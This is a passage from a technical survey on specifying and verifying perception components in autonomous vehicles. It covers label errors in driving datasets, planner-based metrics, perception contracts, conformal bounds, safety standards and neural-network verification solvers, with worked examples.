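These calculations assume that the labels are correct. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked the test sets of ten widely used collections of images, text and sound. An algorithm flagged examples whose labels looked doubtful given a trained model's predictions. Five crowd workers then judged each flagged example, or a random sample of them in the two largest collections. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. By this standard, an average of at least 3.3 per cent of labels were wrong across the ten test sets.

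In ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the workers rejected 2,916 of 50,000 labels. A majority agreed on the algorithm's suggested replacement for only 1,428 of these. For others, most workers saw both objects or neither. The remaining 598 had no majority for any option, so even careful rechecking left them without an agreed answer.

In driving datasets, labels are more often missing than wrong. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had crowd workers relabel four datasets, including two collections of street scenes, KITTI and Cityscapes. Some workers marked every possible object with a point, others drew boxes around the points, and at least 11 people then chose a class for each box. The table compares the new labels with the old, as a percentage of the original number of labels. The "all objects" rows include anything with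 a probability above 50 per cent of belonging to the class, judging by the workers' answers. The "clear objects" rows require a probability of at least 80 per cent and a height of at least 40 pixels.

| Dataset | Missing | Badly placed box | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, all objects | 57.4% | 18.1% | 2.6% |
| KITTI, clear objects | 2.4% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| Cityscapes, all objects | 8.4% | 3.8% | 0.1% |
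| Cityscapes, clear objects | 3.6% | 2.1% | 0.1% |

The 57.4 per cent is partly a matter of convention, because KITTI's makers deliberately marked some crowded or distant regions as "don't care" and the audit counted the objects inside them. The 2.4 per cent is a fairer estimate of outright oversights, but it is still far higher than the failure rates discussed above. If each of 300 million frames contained one pedestrian, about seven million labels would be missing, in a test that was supposed to show no more than a few failures by the component.

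In principle, a person could review every disagreement between the detector and the labels, which would catch cases where the detector is right and the label is missing. But the review would miss a pedestrian in a dark coat whom both the annotator and the detector overlooked. Such shared errors are likely, since similar people, following similar instructions, label both the training data and the test data. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger networks reproduce systematic label errors more than smaller ones do. On the mislabelled pictures, the larger networks scored better than the smaller ones against the original labels and worse against the corrected ones.

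Software can help to find the errors. *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection* (2023) reports a method whose flagged labels turned out to be real errors up to 71.5 per cent of the time on common test sets, and 97 per cent of the time on a company's private one. Those figures don't reveal how many errors the method overlooked. In their audit of KITTI's pedestrians, where they found at least 18 per cent of labels missing or inaccurate, Penquitt and colleagues report that even the best automatic methods missed up to 66 per cent of the errors. (A temporal formula has exposed further inconsistencies in KITTI's labels, without any new annotation.)

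Label errors affect comparisons between components much less than they affect absolute scores. Correcting the labels left model rankings unchanged in the ImageNet case and largely unchanged in the 2026 audit. Ordinary labelled data is usually enough to determine which of two detectors is better, but it is not enough to support a claim that a detector misses one pedestrian in a million.

#### When annotators disagree

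Annotators sometimes disagree because an image is unclear, and sometimes because the definition of a class is. In the KITTI pedestrian audit, Penquitt and colleagues split "Is it a pedestrian?" into "Is it a real human?" and "What is the person doing?" They then multiplied the share of annotators who answered "human" by the share who answered standing, walking or running. The result is a soft label, such as a 70 per cent chance that the box contains a pedestrian.

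This reflects uncertainty better than a single class does, but it is expensive and still imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that probability was on average 0.41 wide with 11 answers to the plain question, and still 0.24 wide with 48 answers per box. Answers also depend on how the question is presented. In the 2026 study, workers who saw a suggested class tended to accept it in some datasets, though hardly at all in KITTI. Someone must also choose a cut-off, because a safety requirement has to specify whether a box on which annotators disagree counts as a missed pedestrian. In KITTI, stricter rules on size and agreement reduced the number of missing labels from 22,710 to 961 on the same images.

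### Hidden objects and unlabelled moments

Labels are least reliable when an object is hidden, which is when a tracker's memory matters. Suppose a pedestrian walks behind a van for 50 of 1,000 frames and the annotators label only the 950 frames in which they can see him. A tracker that drops him and later resumes the old identifier gets a perfect MOTA of 1. A tracker that keeps estimating his position behind the van gets 50 false positives and a MOTA of 0.947. The safer tracker therefore gets the lower score unless the scoring program ignores the hidden stretch.

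Labelling hidden objects can penalise a detector for missing what its sensor cannot see. *AutoVDC* (2025), which used an AI model to look for faulty labels, found 39 wrong annotations in KITTI. Some were boxes around objects almost completely hidden from the camera, perhaps labelled because they were present in the 3D scene data. A camera-based detector can reasonably report nothing there, but this lowers its recall. A dataset can fix this only by recording separately whether an object exists and whether a given sensor can see it.

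Labels are also sparse in time. At two labelled frames a second, as in nuScenes, a perception component can miss an object for 0.4 seconds between labels without affecting any score. A car at 20 m/s covers 8 metres in that time.

A car on the road has no labels to compare its output with, so Cheng and colleagues list indirect checks, such as comparing sensors or testing whether successive outputs are consistent. In *Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems*, Balakrishnan, Puranic and colleagues propose temporal logic for such checks.

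### Weighting errors by their effect on the planner

Labels are the only direct evidence about the task, despite their faults. One labelled pedestrian is enough to show that a detector that never reports pedestrians is wrong, even if the rest of the dataset is poor. The better criticism of labelled data is that the usual scores give a missed car in a distant car park the same weight as a missed car braking just ahead.

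Philion, Kar and Fidler tried to fix this by asking how much each error would change the car's plan. They trained a neural network to predict where a car will drive over the next few seconds, given a map and the objects around it during the previous two. They run this planner once with the labelled objects and once with the detector's, and compare the two predictions. Their measure, planning KL-divergence (PKL), is

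PKL = Σ_Δ Σ_x P_Δ(x) · ln( P_Δ(x) / Q_Δ(x) ),

where P_Δ(x) is the probability of the car being at position x after time Δ if the planner receives the labels, and Q_Δ(x) is the same probability if it receives the detections. If the detector makes no errors, P and Q are equal and PKL is zero.

Suppose a simplified planner has only two options at one moment, and it stops with probability 0.9 if the labelled pedestrian is included in its input and 0.1 if not. The penalty for missing this pedestrian is then 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9) ≈ 1.76. The penalty for missing a pedestrian who doesn't affect the plan is zero.

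In experiments on nuScenes, PKL rose when the researchers deleted vehicles that were closer or faster, while the dataset's own score, which combines mAP with errors in position, size and other attributes, barely changed. The researchers then asked crowd workers which of two sets of errors was more dangerous in 75 scenes where the two scores disagreed. Of 730 responses, 79 per cent agreed with PKL. This is decent evidence that PKL matches common sense, though the researchers doubted that all the workers understood the task, and the evidence comes from judgements of short animations rather than crash data.

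PKL would probably also give different scores to the two detectors with equal recall, although nobody seems to have tested this exact case. The planner receives five snapshots, half a second apart. A single missed frame can remove the pedestrian from at most one snapshot, but towards the end of a two-second gap the pedestrian is missing from nearly all of them.

PKL still needs labels, so a pedestrian whom the annotators missed is also missing from P. It also assumes that other road users don't react to the car during the predicted seconds. If the planner has not learned to slow down for a child on the pavement, failing to detect the child barely affects the score. Philion and colleagues describe a scene that scored very well even though the system detected several pedestrians that weren't there, because the car was waiting at a light. They recommend using PKL alongside other measures.

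*Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), which proposes a later measure of the same family, warns that scores depend on the planner and can be compared only when the planner is the same. It also says that engineers should verify the planner before using it to judge perception. The paper treats this as extra work and not necessarily a drawback, which seems right for a company that has one planner and wants to improve its detector. But a new planner changes the scores even if the detector stays the same, and a low average over a dataset doesn't show how large an error the planner can tolerate before the car hits someone.

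## Deriving perception requirements from the safety of the whole vehicle

An engineer can find out how large a perception error a car tolerates by starting from the vehicle's safety requirement and working backwards. A requirement such as "do not hit the pedestrian" is easy to write down, even though nobody can specify what a pedestrian looks like in pixels. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022) recommend this approach in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*. They accept that formal requirements for a vision network may be "ill-posed", whereas the requirement on the vehicle, such as staying in its lane, is usually fairly obvious.

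They also expect proofs about the whole vehicle to be less pessimistic than proofs about the network alone. Proofs about the network usually have to hold for every image close to a given one, including images that only an attacker would produce. A moving vehicle can recover from an occasional wrong answer, because it travels only a short way between frames and the next answer may be right.

### The longest gap in perception that a car can survive

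Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at 7 m/s². A pedestrian standing in its path comes into view 50 metres ahead, and the brakes take 0.5 seconds to act. The car needs 20²/(2 × 7) = 28.6 metres to stop and covers another 10 metres before the brakes act. That leaves 50 − 28.6 − 10 = 11.4 metres, which the car covers in 0.57 seconds. In general, the longest tolerable gap is

T = (D − v²/(2b))/v − τ,

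where D is the distance to the pedestrian, v the speed, b the braking rate and τ the brake delay.

At 25 frames a second, 0.57 seconds is 14 frames. The perception component can miss the pedestrian in the first 14 frames if it reports them in the 15th, which leaves the planner about a hundredth of a second to react. A tracker that waits for three detections before starting a track uses two of the 14 frames. Placing the pedestrian three metres too far away also reduces the allowance, from 14 frames to 10.

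The allowance changes quickly with the circumstances:

| Speed (m/s) | Braking (m/s²) | Distance to pedestrian (m) | Tolerable gap (s) | Whole frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 | 50 | 0.57 | 14 |
| 15 | 7 | 50 | 1.76 | 44 |
| 20 | 6 | 50 | 0.33 | 8 |
| 20 | 5 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 7 | 40 | 0.07 | 1 |

The requirement has to depend on distance and speed. "Never lose a pedestrian for more than 14 frames" is safe only for a gap that starts when the pedestrian first comes into view. If the component reports the pedestrian once, the planner doesn't brake yet, and the component loses them at 40 metres, as in the last row, only a single missed frame is safe.

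The derivation does not refer to pixels, but it assumes that the planner brakes fully at the first report and that the pedestrian stands still. Testing a component's first detection still requires data labelled with when the pedestrian came into view. Engineers can check the other requirement, that a reported pedestrian stays reported, from the component's output alone.

### Perception contracts

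Some perception components output numbers, such as the car's distance from the centre of its lane, instead of a list of objects. Working backwards from the safety of the vehicle then gives a bound on the error of those numbers. A perception contract states which estimates are acceptable for each true state, and comes with a proof that the vehicle stays safe as long as the estimates are acceptable.

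Hsieh and colleagues built an early version. They write the vehicle's next state as

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, g(h(s(xₜ, e)))),

where x is the true state, e stands for conditions such as lighting and road surface, s is the camera, h the perception component, g the controller and f the vehicle's motion. Engineers can write usable formulas for f and g, but not for s. So the researchers replace the camera and the perception component with a function M, which gives a set of possible estimates for each true state. The vehicle has to stay safe whichever estimate from the set the controller receives.

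To construct M, they divide the states into cells. In each cell they run the real network on images with known true values and fit a linear formula to its outputs. The formula captures any bias, such as placing the car too far left, and gives the centre of a circle of estimates. A solver then looks for the estimate closest to that centre that could make the controller break the safety condition, and the researchers set the radius just short of it. Say the car is 1 metre from the lane centre, the network's average estimate is 0.9 metres, and the nearest dangerous estimate is 0.4 metres. The radius is then just under 0.5 metres.

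This construction proves that the vehicle is safe when M replaces its camera and network. Hsieh and colleagues confirmed this on the controller's C code with CBMC, a tool that checks C programs. They could only measure whether the real network's estimates fall inside the circles.

#### How well a real network fitted

Their first case was a simulated small electric vehicle driving at 2.8 m/s in a lane 4 metres wide. It used LaneNet, a published lane-detection network. The safety condition was that the vehicle's combined error in position and heading never grows. With the finest division, into 160 cells, LaneNet's estimates fell inside the circle for more than 90 per cent of test images in several cells. Each cell had at least 300 images, so the true rate is at most 6.2 percentage points below the measured one, with 90 per cent confidence. This bound applies to images drawn from the same simulated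 mix of roads and lighting.

Some of the lowest scores came from the middle of the lane, the safest position. The error there is nearly zero, so even a tiny misjudgement makes it grow. When the researchers required only that the error stay below a fixed limit, the low scores in the middle disappeared, but those in two corners of the grid, where the researchers locate the truly unsafe states, remained. The pattern was almost the same for a robot that uses a different network to steer between rows of maize and tobacco.

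Hsieh and colleagues conclude that the vehicle is safe in the cells where more than 90 per cent of estimates fall inside the circle. This conclusion is too strong. The controller acts ten times a second, so at 90 per cent about one estimate a second falls outside the circle, where the proof doesn't apply. Many of those estimates are probably harmless, because the circle can extend only as far as the nearest unsafe estimate, even if every other direction is safe. But the proof doesn't establish which ones are harmless. Elsewhere in the paper, they warn against treating the percentage as a probability of safety.

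#### Contracts written as formulas

Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, replace the circles with logical formulas, which can describe irregular shapes. Their theorem guarantees safety under these conditions:

- With perfect perception, the system has an invariant, meaning a condition that is true at the start, stays true at every step and implies safety.
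- The model of the environment allows everything the real environment can do.
- The real camera and network satisfy the contract in every state the system can reach.

Engineers can prove the first condition with established methods. The second is an assumption about the road and the vehicle. Astorga and colleagues stress that nobody can prove the third, because there is no formal description of which images correspond to which true state, so they propose testing it extensively.

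The researchers use a learning program to generate contracts rather than expecting people to write them by hand. One contract first checks whether the sum of the true distance, the true angle, the estimated distance and the estimated angle is at least 0.163, a condition an engineer would be unlikely to guess. The program proposes a formula that admits every harmless estimate in the training data. A solver then searches for an estimate that the formula admits but that would break the invariant. If it finds one, the program tries again with that counterexample added to the data. When the solver returned only false counterexamples, caused by rounding and approximation, the researchers accepted the contract, though they concede that such contracts are technically unproven.

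They tested the method on the same two vehicles. For the electric one, they used 24,144 pairs of true and estimated values and divided its states into 40 regions. Their invariant tolerated small errors near the middle of the lane. For speeds between 2.5 and 3 m/s, the richer of two sets of formulas gave a contract in all 40 regions. At a constant 2.8 m/s, the same set gave a contract in only 33.

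To test whether the contracts generalised, they simulated 800 further drives of 20 seconds each. In regions where every training image had been harmless, the contracts judged 99.9 per cent of new estimates correctly. In the other regions the figure was 80 to 89 per cent, depending on the set of formulas. A proven contract accepts only harmless estimates, so its only possible error is to reject a harmless one. The percentages therefore measure how rarely that happens, not how many estimates met the contract, and they are little evidence of how often LaneNet endangers the vehicle.

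Astorga and colleagues say that the vehicle is evidently not safe with its current network. When the vehicle is at the edge of the road and facing outwards, LaneNet often fails and the controller steers it off the road. Checking each estimate against the invariant located the states in which the network isn't good enough, which an average score over all images would have hidden.

A contract can also expose errors that did no harm when they occurred. In one simulated scene, the vehicle was in the right-hand lane of three, but LaneNet detected only two lanes, so the controller calculated that the vehicle was in the left one and didn't steer back. At low speed this didn't break the invariant, so a monitor that checked only the invariant would have passed the scene. The estimate still violates the contract, because it would be dangerous at a higher speed. Checking a contract requires the vehicle's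 true position, so it can be done on a test track with extra sensors but not on an ordinary road.

### Confusion matrices and missed objects

A bound on estimation error does not cover a pedestrian that the component misses altogether, because there is no estimated distance to compare with the true one. For such errors, Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, start from the confusion matrix, a table of how often a classifier gives each answer for each true class. In their illustrative matrix, the classifier labels a pedestrian correctly with probability 10/15, labels it as some other object with probability 2/15, and detects nothing with probability 3/15.

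The car drives along a road divided into cells and can change its speed by one cell per step. If the latest answer is "pedestrian", it slows down to stop just before the pedestrian's cell. It slows to a crawl if the answer is "object" and speeds up if the answer is "nothing". The probability of moving from one state to the next is therefore the sum of the matrix entries for all answers that lead the controller to make that move. These probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. A program called a model checker then computes the probability that the car meets a requirement written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences. The car must stop in the right cell if there is a pedestrian, must not stop there otherwise, and must never stop earlier.

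If the car starts at its top speed of 10 cells per step, it has just enough room to stop and must slow down at every step. The classifier therefore has to output "pedestrian" or "object" at each of the first nine steps and "pedestrian" at the tenth. The probability that the car stops in time is (12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.089, or about one in eleven, even though the classifier recognises two pedestrians in three. (The paper prints 0.895, which seems to be a misplaced decimal point.)

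The calculation also shows a drawback to raising recall. A classifier that outputs "pedestrian" on weak evidence makes the car stop for litter bins, which violates the requirement not to stop without cause. *Evaluation Metrics for Object Detection for Autonomous Systems* (2022) similarly reports that the choice of a good detector depends significantly on the planner that uses its output.

#### Numbers from a real detector

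*Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, a chapter of Badithela's doctoral thesis, applies the method to PointPillars, a lidar detector, using street scenes from the nuScenes dataset. Of 23,500 labelled pedestrians, the detector found and correctly classified 14,884, or 63 per cent. The rate was between 60 and 66 per cent in every distance band.

Counting every pedestrian is stricter than the planner needs, since a car stops for a group of five even if the detector finds only four. The chapter therefore also measures how often the detector correctly reports a pedestrian somewhere in a distance band. This can be too lenient, because the report counts as correct even if the detector finds a pedestrian behind the car and misses one in front. Dividing each band into patches about as wide as a car gave results in between. By any of these counts, the probability of safe behaviour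 was far below the 0.999999 or more that such applications often require.

The method can also run in reverse. In one illustration, the car must behave correctly towards a pedestrian at distance d with probability at least 0.99(1 − 0.1d). Analysis of the controller shows that this probability is at least 1.58r − 0.622, where r is the share of pedestrians the detector recognises. Combining the two gives

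r ≥ 1.02 − 0.063d.

At a distance of one unit, the detector has to recognise about 96 per cent of pedestrians. An engineer can give this figure to the team that builds the detector. The safety target for the whole car is only an example, though, since it allows the car to fail every time at ten units.

The method draws each frame's detection result from the confusion matrix, independently of the previous frame. Two detectors can have identical confusion matrices even if one has 50 scattered misses and the other has 50 in a row, and the method would give them identical safety probabilities. The result is too optimistic for a pedestrian whom the detector keeps missing, and too pessimistic about isolated misses because the model has no tracker. The model also assumes that the pedestrian doesn't move and that their location is known exactly. Absolute probabilities from such a model deserve little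 trust, but it seems fair to use the model to compare two planners with the same detector.

### Conformal error bounds

Conformal prediction turns a set of recorded errors into a bound with a stated probability. For example, if an engineer sorts 99 recorded errors by size and takes the 95th smallest as the bound, the next error will stay within it with a probability of at least 95 per cent. This holds for any network, provided the 99 recorded errors and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 errors is equally likely.

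Successive frames of one drive are not exchangeable, so each whole drive has to count as one sample. The simplest way to cover a drive of 100 steps is to divide the permitted 5 per cent equally among the steps, which leaves 0.05 per cent for each. This requires at least 1,999 recorded drives and gives very loose bounds. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) tightens the bounds by using the fact that the error depends on the state. For example, camera images blur at high speed. The method divides the states into regions, chosen by a search algorithm, and calculates a separate bound for each.

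They then feed the bounds into reachability analysis, which computes a set Xₖ of all the states the vehicle could be in at step k. The intended guarantee is

P(xₖ ∈ Xₖ for every k from 1 to T) ≥ 1 − α.

If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the vehicle completes a drive of T steps safely with probability at least 1 − α. The guarantee assumes that the engineer knows the vehicle's dynamics and controller exactly. It also assumes that the starting states of the recorded drives and the future one are drawn independently from the same distribution, and that perception errors are distributed the same way in all of these drives. On a simple simulated car with a camera and a one-tenth-scale racing car with lidar, the sets were significantly smaller than those from an earlier method whose bounds vary only with time.

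This approach does not guarantee safety in the worst case. With α at 5 per cent, one drive in twenty may fail, and all the failures could happen at the same junction. A smaller α requires more data, because the basic method needs at least 1/α − 1 recorded drives. Limiting failures to one in a million would take about a million drives, which raises the same problem as trying to demonstrate safety through test mileage.

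Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, use conformal prediction while the machine is running. Their example is an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. The perception component reports a set of positions that contains the true one with a chosen probability, rather than a single position. A "shield" then permits an action only if it is acceptable from every position in the set. An action is acceptable if the risk of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps is at most λ, assuming good steering and perfect perception afterwards.

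For an aircraft with perfect perception, they prove that the risk over n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ, if the aircraft starts safely and always has a permitted action. With λ at 0.001, the bound for 100 steps is 9.5 per cent. For real perception they aim for a weaker guarantee, that with probability at least 1 − α the action leaves a safe continuation open, assuming perfect perception from then on. This guarantee is straightforward to obtain only if the calibration images come from the distribution that the shielded aircraft will encounter, and the shield changes where the aircraft goes. In their experiments, which represented perception by confusion matrices, the shield reduced the risk compared with a shield that trusts a single estimate.

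### Leaving the network out of the safety argument

All these methods still have to establish something about the network. Another option is to let the network drive and rely on a simpler component to prevent collisions. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal et al., 2022) analyses an existing lidar algorithm that groups neighbouring laser returns into obstacles by geometry, without learned parameters. It derives strict bounds on what the algorithm can detect, and an engineer can use these bounds to work out how good the lidar has to be.

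A hypothetical lidar shows why it is feasible to prove such limits. If its beams are 0.4 degrees apart vertically, they are 35 centimetres apart at a distance of 50 metres. A standing adult 1.7 metres tall must cross at least four of them, whereas a box 30 centimetres high can fit between two. The only fact about pedestrians this calculation requires is their height, so it needs no description of what they look like.

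However, the algorithm detects only that something is there. It can't distinguish a child from a bush, so it can't predict that the child may run. Rain and dust also reflect laser light, and a very dark surface may reflect too little to detect. The algorithm is therefore suitable as a last line of defence that triggers the brakes, but it is a poor replacement for the main perception component.

*Certified Control* (Jackson et al., 2021) keeps the learned software in charge but requires evidence that each proposed action is safe. The main controller submits this evidence, called a certificate, to a small checking program. For lidar, the evidence can be a selection of laser returns from across the lane ahead, dense enough that no obstacle above a certain size could stand between them. If the certificate fails the check, the car falls back on a safe action such as braking. The controller can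 use any method to find the evidence, and because the checker only has to test it, the checker can be small enough for formal verification.

This division of labour works for "the lane is clear", which can be checked geometrically, but it would fail for the class "pedestrian", because a program that can check that answer can also find it. The designers give up some availability in exchange, since a car that brakes whenever it can't prove the road is clear may brake for steam from a manhole, and sudden braking on a motorway is itself dangerous. The check also depends on the sensor, because even correct reasoning from false laser returns doesn't prove that the lane is clear.

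### What the standards ask for

Standards for road vehicles also start from the safety of the whole vehicle, and they don't set a general detection rate. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as when a neural network processing camera images misses a pedestrian in low sun. Manufacturers following the standard have to look for the conditions that trigger such failures, set criteria for acceptable risk, and provide evidence about both known and unknown hazardous scenarios.

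Under ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 document on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, developers are to derive the requirements on a learned component from the safety requirements of the system around it, define the inputs the component must handle, and manage its data accordingly. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, sets no minimum score for the detector but requires a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that an assessor can examine.

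A requirement such as "no more than 14 missed frames at 20 m/s" would fit well in any of these documents, along with its derivation, but none of them gives a method for proving that a network meets it. A supplier who claims conformity therefore tells the buyer about a process and an argument, and the buyer still has to ask for the number of missed frames.

### The conditions behind the requirement

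A sceptic could reply that deriving requirements from vehicle safety only replaces one specification problem with another. The derivation doesn't need a definition of what a pedestrian looks like, but it assumes a sight distance of 50 metres, and a conformal bound assumes that future drives resemble the recorded ones. Nobody can list every condition that affects a network, just as nobody can list every way a pedestrian can look.

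Hsieh and colleagues largely accept this. They write that engineers may not know all the environmental factors that affect a camera image, so proving anything mathematically about the camera makes no sense. Their results also depend on the chosen conditions, since the circles covered more of LaneNet's estimates when the test images showed only two-lane roads. The vehicle that mistook three lanes for two did so without fog or snow, and a list of permitted weather would hardly have excluded that scene.

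The sceptic is right about every claim that the network's error stays within some bound. But the other assumptions concern speed, braking rate and sight distance, which people can read, dispute and measure, and the car can respond when these change. If fog cuts the sight distance from 50 metres to 40, slowing from 20 m/s to 17.3 m/s restores the full allowance of 14 frames. The fog may also make the network miss detections in more frames, and that effect still has to be tested.

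## Requirements on single images: robustness, and human sight as the reference

A car's perception component must still find a pedestrian when fog makes the image greyer. Engineers can specify this without defining a pedestrian, by requiring the component's answer to stay the same when an image changes in a way that shouldn't matter. Deciding which changes shouldn't matter is hard. Most verification researchers have chosen tiny changes to pixel values because these are easy to write as a formula.

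The resulting property is called local robustness. A classifier f is locally robust at an image x⁰, within a distance ε, if

f(x) = f(x⁰) for every image x with |xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ| ≤ ε for every i,

where xᵢ is the i-th number in the image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 2/255, each colour value may move up or down by two of the 255 steps between its minimum and maximum. Even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels then has about 10²¹⁴⁷ permitted variants. Nobody could test them all, although a person could hardly tell any two of them apart.

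### Carrying intervals through a small network

A made-up network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs is enough to show how a proof works:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- pedestrian score = h₁
- car score = h₂ + 0.35

For the input (0.6, 0.4), the pedestrian score is 1.0 and the car score is 0.55, so the network outputs "pedestrian". Interval bound propagation checks whether this output can change when each input moves by up to ε. It computes lower and upper bounds on each unit's value from the bounds on the units before it. With ε = 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5. The difference x₁ − x₂ therefore lies between 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

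| Quantity | Original value | Range for ε = 0.1 | Range for ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| x₂ | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| h₁ | 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| h₂ | 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.6 |
| Pedestrian score | 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| Car score | 0.55 | 0.35 to 0.75 | 0.35 to 0.95 |

For ε = 0.1, the lowest pedestrian score (0.8) is above the highest car score (0.75), which proves the network robust. For ε = 0.2, the ranges overlap, so the method proves nothing. The network may still be robust, because interval arithmetic computes each range separately, without requiring both scores to come from the same image. The pedestrian score falls to 0.6 only if x₁ is 0.4, and the car score reaches 0.95 only if x₁ is 0.8, so these two scores can't occur together.

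### How complete solvers tighten the bounds

A complete solver eventually either proves the property or finds a counterexample, if it has enough time. It usually starts by keeping some of the information that intervals throw away. For ε = 0.2, x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.6, and over that range h₂ never rises above the straight line 0.75(x₁ − x₂) + 0.15. Substituting this line for h₂ gives

pedestrian − car ≥ 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.5.

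The right-hand side is lowest at x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.2, where it equals −0.05. Plain intervals gave 0.6 − 0.95 = −0.35, so the new bound is much better, but it still isn't positive.

The solver now splits the problem into two cases. If x₁ is at least x₂, then h₂ is exactly x₁ − x₂, and the pedestrian score exceeds the car score by 2x₂ − 0.35, which is at least 0.05. If x₁ is smaller than x₂, then h₂ is zero and the difference is x₁ + x₂ − 0.35, which is at least 0.25. The pedestrian score is higher in both cases, so the network is robust for ε = 0.2. It is not robust for ε = 0.3, because the input (0.6, 0.1) gives a pedestrian score of 0.7 and a car score of 0.85.

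Each hidden unit that could be either zero or positive may double the number of cases, so 30 such units could give more than a billion. Good solvers avoid checking most of them individually because one bound can often settle a group of cases. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe how α,β-CROWN, the winning tool, combines bounding and splitting. It adjusts the slopes of its straight lines to tighten the bound as far as it can, splits the cases that remain open, and does the arithmetic on a graphics processor.

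### What the solvers can prove in 2026

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams worked on 16 regular sets of problems. A year later, the competition had thirteen tools and 24 regular sets, with 3,373 problems in total. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of them, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

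That figure is weak evidence about cameras on cars. Of the 3,373 problems, 1,080 concern small networks that classify sentences, with 30 numbers as input, and another 186 concern aircraft collision avoidance, with five numbers as input. The people who proposed the problems for several image sets removed the easy ones beforehand. The largest network in the regular track, the image classifier VGG16, has 138 million parameters, but it accounts for only 18 problems, some of which allow only one pixel to change.

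A better guide is the share of ordinary test images on which a network is both correct and provably robust. Ladner and colleagues report this share for six networks trained to make proofs easier, four of which are shown in the table. CIFAR-10 consists of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet of 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes. The solver had 1,000 seconds per image.

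| Images and permitted change | Network | Right on the original | Right and proved robust | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

The network trained for the larger change gets far more of the original images wrong. The wider network is slightly more accurate than the standard one, but the solver proved fewer of its answers and ran out of time more than twice as often. Akinwande and colleagues likewise found that the most accurate perception network for their braking car was the hardest to verify.

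The solvers also make mistakes. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and a new tool called Agate gave 955, partly because of a last-minute bug. The winner gave one such answer, and the runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none while settling 3,108 problems, although its developers had written it in two months with an AI coding assistant. An engineer who relies on a proof should therefore ask which tool produced it and whether a second tool gives the same result. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that other software can check.

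### Why boxes are harder to verify than classes

To verify a classification, a solver has to show that one output is larger than another, which is a linear condition on the outputs. A detector's box is correct if it overlaps the labelled box enough, usually with an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5. Computing the IoU takes products and a division, so the result is neither linear nor piecewise linear.

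Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) tackled this problem for Airbus and the French research organisation ONERA in *Verification for Object Detection*. As far as they knew, nobody had fully addressed it before. Their detector finds a runway in the camera image of an approaching aircraft. An existing solver computes a range for each edge of the predicted box, and a second step calculates the lowest IoU that any box within those ranges could have.

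Interval arithmetic does the second step badly because it bounds the overlap and the size of the predicted box separately. Suppose the labelled box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the solver has shown that each edge of the predicted box is within 4 pixels of the label. The overlap can be as small as 32 × 92 = 2,944, and the predicted box can be as large as 48 × 108 = 5,184. The formula then gives 2,944 / (4,000 + 5,184 − 2,944) = 0.47, which is below the threshold. But these two values come from different boxes, since a predicted box of the largest size would cover the label completely.

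Cohen and colleagues noticed that the IoU always falls as an edge moves away from its labelled position, wherever the other edges are. The worst box therefore has every edge at one end of its range, so only 16 boxes need to be checked. In the example, the smallest box is the worst, with an IoU of 2,944 / 4,000 = 0.74, and the proof succeeds.

The improvement was large in practice. The table gives the share of boxes that Cohen and colleagues proved stable on 40 synthetic 256-by-256-pixel images of one airport in Reykjavík. The network had three convolutional and three fully connected layers.

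| Permitted change | Size | Interval arithmetic | Exact worst box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, separate for each pixel | 0.0004 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| Noise, separate for each pixel | 0.0006 | 2.8% | 75.0% |
| Noise, separate for each pixel | 0.0008 | 0% | 27.8% |
| Brightness, same for all pixels | 0.004 | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| Brightness, same for all pixels | 0.008 | 11.1% | 66.7% |

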